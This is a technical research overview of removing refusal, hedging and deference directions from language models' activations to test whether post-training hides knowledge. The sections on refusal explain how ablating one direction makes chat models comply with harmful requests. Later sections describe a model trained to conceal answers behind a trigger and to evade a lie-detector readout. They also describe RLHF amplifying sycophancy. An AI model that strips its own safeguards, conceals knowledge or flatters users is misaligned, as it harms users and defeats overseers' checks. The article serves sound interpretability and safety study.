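# Removing hedging, deference and refusal directions from language models to find suppressed knowledge

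## Background: post-training, activations and how a direction is removed

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a model further, until it answers questions, refuses some of them, hedges on others and, in many cases, denies having feelings. Some of these behaviors correspond to directions in the lists of numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can find such a direction, remove it while the model runs, and compare the new answer with the old one. If a model that used to refuse or hedge now answers correctly, it may already have had the knowledge, and the further training may have suppressed it. Alternatively, removing the direction may have disturbed the model in a way that produced the answer.

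### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to better predict each next token. The resulting base model writes fluently but is a poor assistant, because it treats an instruction as text to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Given "Name the capital of France", it may well continue with "Name the capital of Spain", since quiz questions often come in lists.

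Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns what form its answers should take by imitating example dialogues. In preference tuning, it learns which answers people prefer. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative answers, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the model's answers, for example by running a unit test on code the model has written.

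Few developers publish the data for every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the amounts. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, then went through SFT on 2.27 million prompts and DPO on 200,000 pairs of answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning that followed used about 105,000 prompts. Roughly 89,600 of the SFT prompts, or 4%, came from safety datasets, and another 290 concerned the model's own identity. The model scored 65.8 on a safety benchmark after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. A conspicuous habit can therefore come from a small part of the training data.

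Olmo 3 also shows that the line between base models and post-trained models is not perfectly sharp. Late in base training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed in instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. Anyone who uses a base model to see what a system was like before it became an assistant has to allow for this.

The expectation that post-training might hide knowledge comes from a popular view called the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages mainly teach it which format and style to use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) traces the hypothesis to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. In support, Laubrock cites findings that a suitable prompt, or a few well-chosen examples, can get much of an assistant's behaviour out of a base model. If the hypothesis is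 right, training a model to refuse or hedge leaves the underlying knowledge more or less intact.

### How a model learns to refuse, hedge and defer

Developers want models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's (2025) published guidelines for model behaviour tell its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. Different training stages can contribute different parts of this behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares a model after SFT with the same model after SFT and DPO, both trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. SFT made the refusals more fluent. DPO improved the decision about when to refuse, so that the model still refused every harmful prompt but wrongly refused only 11% of the harmless ones. However, its Hausa got worse, and 94–95% of its refusals were rated low quality,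 because DPO rewarded refusing over complying and did not reward good prose. Models thus learn how to word a refusal and when to refuse partly separately.

OpenAI also wants its models to express uncertainty, as one way to limit the damage from mistakes. Pretraining alone does not seem to teach this well. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tests older, small models that never went through RLHF, including GPT-2 XL. On a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, invented history scored 2.5 to 3.9 times as high as real history for GPT-2 XL. Yet the model used phrases such as "I don't know" or "perhaps" no more often when asked about unfamiliar matters. The test had only 30 English questions, and finding a text unexpected is a weak form of knowing that one doesn't know. Still, the result suggests that how much a model hedges depends more on the conventions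 of its training text than on any internal signal of doubt.

Developers can then add hedges in a separate fine-tuning step. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model's answers repeatedly, uses the samples to estimate the model's confidence in each assertion, and rewrites the answers with hedges that match. This is meant to change the phrasing without changing how likely the model is to make each assertion. Ordinary post-training does not include this matching step, so the hedges it produces may or may not reflect the model's confidence.

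Deference is different again, because nobody orders it. *SpecEval* (2025) recalls an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own specification; OpenAI blamed a poor weighting of feedback signals. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how preference tuning can have this effect. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its reward r:

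new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(x, y))

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the trained model agrees 40% of the time. A slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to cause this if the reward model learns it.

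Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The same mathematics implies that the effect nearly vanishes where the base model gives the same answer whatever the user believes. Preference tuning should therefore teach deference mostly on questions where the model's answer already varied with the user's belief, and on those questions it is less clear that the deference hides a firm answer.

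### Activations and the residual stream

To find such habits inside a model one has to look at how it processes a prompt. The model splits the text into tokens and keeps a vector, usually a list of thousands of numbers, for each token position. The vector passes through several dozen layers. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in two steps:

x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

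next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and its values at a particular layer and position the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and starts again with that token added. The layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it.

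A chat model also receives a few special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Information flows only forwards through the text, so at these tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not started to reply. This makes them a good place to look for whatever determines the kind of reply.

### Linear directions

Single numbers in the residual stream seldom have a clear meaning. Many researchers hypothesise that properties such as the sentiment of a text, its language or the truth of a statement correspond to directions instead. A direction v is a vector of length 1, and the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along it. The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Some theoretical work offers reasons why models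 that predict text well should develop this geometry. However, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026) that it is unclear precisely why intervening on these directions works.

In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Later that year Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which obtains the vector by averaging over many contrasting examples. They used it to steer the chat model Llama 2 on a range of behaviours, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) recount in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. Other researchers had meanwhile been erasing concepts from models' representations by projection. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Refusal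 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took a difference of averages and projected it out of 13 chat models, which then largely stopped refusing.

### Finding a direction

The procedure that Arditi and colleagues followed is a good example because they explain each choice. They started with a set of 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a way to break into a secured location, and a set of 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. What the direction represents depends on how the two sets differ, and they differ in topic and danger as well as in whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might equally stand for "harm".

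Contrastive activation addition can pair one question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. This holds the topic fixed, but it requires reading the activations at the answer token, where they may not resemble those in the prompt. For that reason, *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by whether the model actually shows the behaviour.

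Next, Arditi and colleagues ran every prompt through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer and at each token after the instruction. For each combination of layer and position they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts, averaged them over the harmless ones, and subtracted. Whatever varies at random within each set tends to cancel, and what separates the sets remains. With activations of just three numbers the calculation might look like this:

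average on harmful prompts = (4, 6, 1)

average on harmless prompts = (1, 2, 1)

difference in means = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5

v = (3, 4, 0) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out prompts and chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals of the harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) below 0.1. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output may represent little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals. Removing such a direction would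 block the word without changing the model's decision to refuse.

This search took little compute because refusals are so uniform. Arditi and colleagues could test a candidate direction by checking the probability that the reply would start with a typical refusal token such as "I", without generating the whole reply. This shortcut isn't available for subtler habits.

The last step is to compare the model's replies with and without the intervention. Arditi and colleagues did this with 100 new harmful requests per model, always selecting the most probable next token so that random sampling couldn't contribute to the difference. They counted replies containing stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Since a reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, they also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether the content was harmful. Neither score measures whether the content is true,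 which is the main thing to check for a claim about suppressed knowledge, though it didn't matter for a study of refusal.

### Removing a direction and adding it

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If h = (5, 5, 2) and v is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above, the component of h along v is h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 7. Subtracting 7v = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). Nothing remains along v, since h'·v = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 0. The third number is still 2 because the third number of v is 0.

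Later layers could write the direction back into the residual stream, so Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every token position and in every layer, both before and after the attention step. Replacing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W' = W − vvᵀW achieves the same result permanently, because the model can then no longer write along v.

Activation steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction instead:

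h' = h + av

With a = −3, the same activation becomes (5, 5, 2) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.2, 2.6, 2), and its component along v falls from 7 to 4. With a = 5, the average harmless activation (1, 2, 1) becomes (4, 6, 1), which is the harmful average. To make a model refuse harmless requests, Arditi and colleagues likewise added the whole difference in means, only at the layer from which they had taken it.

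Steering takes no account of what is already there, a limitation that Marshall and colleagues stress. Consider a second activation, (1, 0.5, 2), with a component of only 1. Ablation takes 7 from the first activation and 1 from the second, and both end at zero. Steering with a = −7 also brings the first to zero, but it drives the second to −6. (Zero is itself a debatable target: in the example, the average harmless prompt sits at 2.2.)

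The strength a must also be chosen carefully. Vogels and colleagues describe how a push that is too weak fails to change the behaviour, while one that is too strong takes activations outside the range the model normally produces, until its text becomes incoherent. Between these extremes the change can be sudden. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements typical of, for instance, a narcissist, and varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. Each had a regular, additive effect on the log-odds of an answer in character, and a formula built on this predicted the model's responses to settings it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. Additive changes in log-odds give an S-shaped curve in probability, so near the tipping point a slight increase in a flips the answer. An abrupt switch under steering is therefore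 expected and is not by itself evidence of suppressed knowledge.

### Over-subtraction

Some experiments put a multiplier on the ablation formula:

h' = h − a(h·v)v

The component along v is then (1 − a) times what it was. For h = (5, 5, 2):

| a | h' | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5, 2) | 7 |
| 0.5 | (2.9, 2.2, 2) | 3.5 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (−1.3, −3.4, 2) | −3.5 |
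| 2 | (−3.4, −6.2, 2) | −7 |

Only a = 1 removes the direction. Below 1 some of it remains, and above 1 the component changes sign. At a = 2 the component has its original size but the opposite sign, so 2 becomes −2 and −2 becomes 2. If v separates doubtful from confident answers, a = 2 turns strong doubt into an equally strong push towards confidence. A confident answer afterwards is then weak evidence of what the model would do with no signal either way. Over-subtraction reverses the sign of every activation's component along v, whereas ablation sets them all to zero and steering shifts them all by the same amount.

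Overshooting is tempting because it can work better. Marshall and colleagues built a method that sets the component to a chosen value, on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless prompts and 1 is the average for harmful ones. With Llama 3 8B, they controlled refusal most reliably at −0.5 and 1.5, beyond both averages. Such settings are good for controlling a model, but less suitable for learning what it would answer without the habit, because they combine removing the habit with pushing the model in the opposite direction.

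### What each test shows

Ablation tests whether a direction v is needed for a behaviour. If a model that normally refuses harmful requests stops refusing them when v is removed, those refusals depended on v. Addition tests whether v is enough to produce the behaviour. If a model starts refusing innocuous requests when v is added, v can cause refusal without a harmful prompt. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests and called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

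Both tests can mislead. A model might represent the same habit along several directions, in which case removing one changes nothing and wrongly suggests that it plays no part. The direction v may also represent more than the habit it is named after, so removing it affects other things too. Adding a large enough multiple of v may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Both tests also measure only behaviour, so they can show that a refusal depended on v but not whether the text that replaces it draws on stored information or is invented.

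### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

A difference in means is one of several ways to get a direction. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression) that predicts a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and researchers can ablate the direction perpendicular to that boundary or steer along it. They also use probes without intervening on the model, to check whether it represents something that its answers don't reflect.

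Laubrock compared probes with models' answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average, lowering d′, a measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart, by 0.34. In another task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes were nearly perfect in every model. Several base models answered poorly, but post-training fixed their answers. Post-training can therefore widen or close the gap between what a probe detects and the model's answers. Simple counts of word sequences also distinguished the human texts from the AI texts, so the probes in the first task may have detected surface regularities that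 were present in the activations but that the model never used as evidence of authorship.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. They can then add or remove it with the formulas above. This method can find features that nobody thought to build a contrast for, but it takes more effort and the quality of the autoencoders varies. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that training autoencoders on every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, took about a week on one high-end graphics processor, and that the one at layer 6 performed significantly better than all the others despite identical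 training.

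## What it means for training to conceal knowledge

Deciding whether a correct answer that appears after ablation was suppressed knowledge requires a definition of knowing. It also requires ruling out other reasons a model might fail a question, most of which don't involve concealment.

### When a model knows something

The simplest test of whether a model knows a fact is whether it correctly completes a sentence about it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare this test with definitions of knowledge from philosophy and find it too weak. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but give "Hamburg" when the wording changes. Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge, but most of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues review exclude lucky guesses. Some also require consistency with related facts, so a model that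 knows a footballer's club should also get his league right. *Beyond Questions* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have not settled on a practical definition, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that the conditions for attributing knowledge to language models are unclear.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles its training text, such as a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it can answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. In both cases, more than half of the model's sampled answers must be correct.

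Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. A large gap between what a model stores and what it answers is therefore normal, even for encyclopedia facts that developers have no reason to hide.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

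Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge in a way that researchers can compute. They take a list of candidate answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and score each one using the model. K is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of calling it correct when asked to check it. An internal score can also use activations, for example through a probe. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

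One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, giving a K of 0.375, because the model put 76% of its probability on "BMW". Asking the model to check each candidate ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

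The full study tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and trained the probe on separate questions. The probe beat the best external score for every model and subject, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

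This is good evidence that models can internally distinguish correct answers that they fail to produce. But the study included no base models, so it provides no evidence that post-training is responsible. The prompts also asked for only a name, which left little room for hedging. As with Laubrock's probes, the model may be unable to use the information the probe detects. Knowledge counts as suppressed only if the model can use it and post-training keeps it out of normal answers.

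### Four reasons for a missing answer

A model may never have learned the fact, because it was rare in the training text or the model was too small to retain it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts and the largest 23%. Removing a direction cannot recover a fact the model never encoded, but it can lead the model to guess.

Alternatively, post-training may have erased or changed the fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned models on a mixture of facts they already knew and facts they did not. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Training on known facts alone caused no such loss. The damage came mainly from interference between similar items. After learning that an invented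 place with a city-like name was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the invented names with random codes almost eliminated the harm. This interference changes the stored associations, so there is little reason to expect that removing a hedging direction would repair them.

Ordinary post-training seems to leave most facts in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) swapped activations between pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France" to find which layers and tokens determined whether the model called a statement true. The resulting maps for the base model Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained versions were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

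Training conceals a fact when the model still holds it and could state it, but doesn't because of its post-training. In practice, Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts a fact as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if no such input can. Dingeto then looked for a difference between concealed and erased facts inside the model. The method reads the model's activations at each option of a multiple-choice question and checks which option's activations lie furthest along a direction that separates correct from incorrect options on questions the model answers properly.

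With a version of Gemma 2 9B that Dingeto had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, this readout still picked the correct option 85% of the time. On questions whose answers the model did not know, it did so 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. After a procedure designed to remove hazardous knowledge, the figure fell from 85% to 39%, about the same as for unknown questions. The readout cannot distinguish an erased fact from one the model never learned, since both leave nothing to detect. Dingeto also showed that a model can be trained to evade the readout. Procedures meant to remove knowledge do not always succeed. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) applied 12 such methods to image classifiers, and for most of them, steering restored much of the supposedly deleted information.

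Finally, a model may state a fact in some contexts but not in others, even when no habit such as hedging or refusal suppresses it. For example, it may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that venue. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognised the answers to such reversed questions in multiple-choice form about as well as the answers to direct questions, but produced them less often. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that appears hidden may often be like this, and that the right prompt would elicit it.

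In practice this overlaps with concealment, because role-play may also elicit concealed facts. The two differ in their cause. Post-training has concealed a fact only if the base model would have produced it in reply to the same question.

### The four premises

To get from a changed answer to suppressed knowledge takes four premises:

- P1: Post-training installed the behaviour (the refusal, hedge or deference) or tied it to this direction.
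- P2: The direction carries the behaviour and not the content of the answer.
- P3: The new answer draws on information the model already held, and the intervention did not create it.
- P4: The new answer is correct by an independent standard.

If P1 to P4 all hold, training concealed knowledge. Each can fail while the others hold. A lucky guess satisfies P4 but not P3, and a misconception that the model absorbed in pretraining satisfies P3 but not P4. If only P1 fails, the model had the answer, but something other than post-training concealed it.

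### Testing P1 and P2

The main objection to P1 is that the base model may have already learned the habit from human writing. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, against 98% for the chat version. They computed a refusal direction for each model. Removing the chat model's own direction from the chat model cut its refusals to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Post-training therefore made refusal far more common and tied it to a different direction, which strongly supports P1 in this case.

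In the same study, the direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and the base model's version steered the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own. Intervening on that direction therefore alters something the model learned in pretraining rather than removing a restriction added in post-training.

The most useful check for P1 is to ask the base model the same question, after a few sample questions and answers so that it treats the text as a quiz. If it answers correctly where the assistant hedges, post-training made the difference. If it also fails, there may have been no knowledge for post-training to conceal. The comparison is harder to interpret for models like Olmo 3, whose base training already included instructions.

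P2 can fail when the contrasting prompts differ in more than the habit, as they did for the refusal direction. For example, if the hedged answers concern obscure subjects and the confident answers concern familiar ones, the difference in means partly represents familiarity. Removing that direction could make the model treat obscure subjects as familiar and answer confidently whether or not it has an answer stored.

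Some directions change the content of an answer. Dingeto added the direction for correct options to the activations at a wrong option, and Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. For a true-or-false question, moving the activations along a truth direction switches the answer. Such an intervention can produce an incorrect answer as easily as a correct one.

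One way to test P2 is to find the direction with prompts on one set of topics and remove it on different ones. A single direction can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so if removing it releases correct answers to many of them, the direction probably encodes a habit. Ordinary answers that don't involve the habit should stay the same. Asking the question in another language also helps, because if a direction found with English prompts releases the answer in Korean too, it is not just promoting particular English words. A failure in the other language would prove little, since models can be less accurate in some languages anyway. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 open models had an average accuracy on multi-token answers of 28% in English and 13% in Arabic.

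### Testing P3 and P4

An intervention can help a model produce an answer it did not know. For example, Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on multi-token answers, depending on the model. But they point out that someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known the answer.

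Two tests were meant to separate recall from guessing. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned towards an answer 16 times without the cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. The second test compared the correct start with a wrong one of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models evidently held some of the answers, though the second result is also consistent with a lot of guessing.

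A direction computed from unrelated prompts contains much less information about a particular answer than the answer's first token does. It can still push the model into answering, and some of those answers will be right by chance, perhaps half of them on yes-or-no questions. Questions with many possible answers, like those of Gekhman and colleagues, are therefore much better tests than questions with few.

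Sampling the model repeatedly before the intervention shows whether it could already produce the answer. If the intact model gives the correct name in 5 of 100 samples and the ablated model gives it in 90, the ablation has probably surfaced knowledge the model already had. The model may still know an answer that never appears in the samples. On 9% of questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified an answer that 1,000 samples had missed. Experimenters can also check without ablation, by asking the model for a best guess or supplying some context. If it then gives the answer, the information was in the model.

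Researchers should also test the ablated model on questions it cannot answer, because an intervention that merely makes it more assertive will produce answers to those as well. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Hidden, Not Deleted* with a small network that they trained to report which features were present in an input, and then to stop reporting one of them. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, made the network report the feature again. The share of comparisons in which an input with the feature scored above one without it rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.82. Another change also made the output larger, but the share was only 0.16 because the network now responded more strongly when the feature was absent. Both changes would look like recovery in a test that used only inputs with the feature. The network is tiny compared with a language model, but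 the same mistake is easy to make with ablation. A random-direction control guards against a related mistake by showing how much any disturbance of that size would change the answers.

P4 needs an answer key that does not depend on the model, because a fluent, confident and consistent answer can still be false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model produces a falsehood by following an association it learned in training, its activations largely overlap with those for correct recall. A false answer can therefore recur in every sample and look like a remembered fact internally. Researchers should fix the key in advance and count wrong answers as well as right ones, since otherwise they may notice only the answers that seem to reveal hidden knowledge. Politically censored facts make good test questions because the public record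 supplies the key. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models to test steering, prefilled replies and several other methods.

### One question in all four cases

Suppose there is a lighthouse at a place called Marrowick, and that Ellen Tarrant designed it. (Both are invented.) An assistant that has learned to hedge is asked who designed the lighthouse. Researchers sample many answers before and after removing a hedging direction, put the same question to the base model, and try giving the assistant a passage about the lighthouse that stops just short of the designer's name. The predictions are:

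| Case | Base model | Assistant before ablation | Assistant after ablation | Assistant with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the fact | Various wrong names | "I don't know" | Various wrong names | "I don't know" or wrong names |
| Post-training erased or changed it | Tarrant | "I don't know", or one wrong name | Wrong names, or the same wrong name | "I don't know" or wrong names |
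| Holds it but does not say it | Tarrant | "I don't know" | Tarrant | "I don't know" or Tarrant |
| Says it only in some contexts | Mostly wrong names | "I don't know" | Mostly wrong names, occasionally Tarrant | Tarrant |

A single sample from the ablated model can't distinguish these cases, because "Tarrant" can also appear in the last case, and by luck in any of them. The base model's answers are also needed to tell a fact the model never learned from one it lost. Only the third case combines a base model that answers, an assistant that doesn't, and an ablated assistant that answers reliably. These predictions assume that the researchers have found the right direction and that nothing else blocks the answer. If several mechanisms cause the hedging, the model may still say "I don't know" after the ablation even though it stores the name.

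### Self-reports and honest ignorance

Anyone could look up the answer to the lighthouse question, but there is nothing comparable to look up when a model denies being conscious and then, with some direction removed, says that it is. This makes P4 the hardest to establish, and the other checks offer limited help. A base model may well write that it is conscious, but it learned to write from people, who say they are conscious. Agreement across samples or languages would show that the claim is stable, but a claim copied from human writing could be just as stable. P2 is doubtful as well, since removing a direction that carries denial may leave the model little option but to affirm. Researchers can check some narrower self-reports where they know the right answer, for example by planting a concept in the activations and asking the model whether it notices anything.

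An assistant's "I don't know" may be accurate. Suppose it is asked who designed a building, and it assigns 40% probability to Tarrant, 35% to another architect and 25% to various others. "I don't know" is then a fair answer. If the hedge is removed, it answers Tarrant, which happens to be correct. If its probabilities are well calibrated, it will be right on about 40 of 100 such questions and wrong on about 60. A researcher who reported only the 40 would seem to have uncovered 40 hidden facts, even though hedging was appropriate on all 100. The hedge conceals knowledge if the assistant also says "I don't know" to questions that the base model answers correctly nearly every time.

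## Refusal: how many directions, and what appears when they are removed

Researchers can remove refusal more reliably than any other behavior that post-training gives a model. Refusal is also easy to measure, since a model usually either declines a request or answers it. This makes it a good test of how far ablation can support a claim about suppressed knowledge. Experiments have shown a good deal about what causes refusals, but few check whether the answers that replace refusals are true.

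### The original result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Ablation greatly reduced refusals. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it cut the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that the judging model classed as safe from 97% to 15%. The ablated model could still write out a stock refusal when a user asked it to repeat one, so ablation had not simply blocked the words.

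Arditi and colleagues also measured how closely activations in four pairs of base and chat models aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. In both models of each pair, alignment was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Base models refuse much less often, so before post-training the direction probably represented something about the request, such as its harmfulness, and post-training then made refusal depend on it. This interpretation is enough for P1. It is also compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that removing a base model's own refusal direction hardly affects the chat model, because a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones along many directions, and post-training need only have used one of them.

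Removing the direction did little damage to most other abilities. On five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning, scores fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B's score in school mathematics dropped from 48 to 42. The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower after ablation. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B replied that no conclusive evidence supports this. The ablated version also mentioned the lack of proof, but went on to suggest reasons for a cover-up.

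Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse. But if refusal had been holding back true answers to these questions, removing it should have raised the scores. Instead, the models seem to have become less likely to correct false assumptions. That counts against P2, the premise that the direction carries only the habit, not the content of the answer.

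The replies to harmful requests reveal little about knowledge either. Many of the test requests, such as those for harassment or disinformation, are writing tasks, so a model that complies shows that it can write but doesn't reveal a fact it had concealed.

### Refusals that survive the removal of one direction

Some of the original results suggested that one direction might not account for all refusals. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 7B complied with 80% when it received only the request, but with 23% when the conversation began with Llama 2's default system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the user's first message), which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Ablated Qwen models complied almost as often when given Llama 2's system prompt as when given their own. An instruction can apparently cause refusals that don't depend on the direction,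 at least in Llama 2.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They removed up to five directions at once and checked whether each additional direction gave more control. For harmful requests, one direction was enough both to cause refusals and to stop them, and three different ways of computing it worked about equally well. One direction was not enough when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless requests. Wang and colleagues then computed new directions from refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions. Even five of these did not fully control the refusals, and in Qwen, removing three or more began to make the text incoherent. Refusal that comes from safety training may therefore be nearly one-dimensional in these small models, while refusal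 that the prompt asks for is more complicated.

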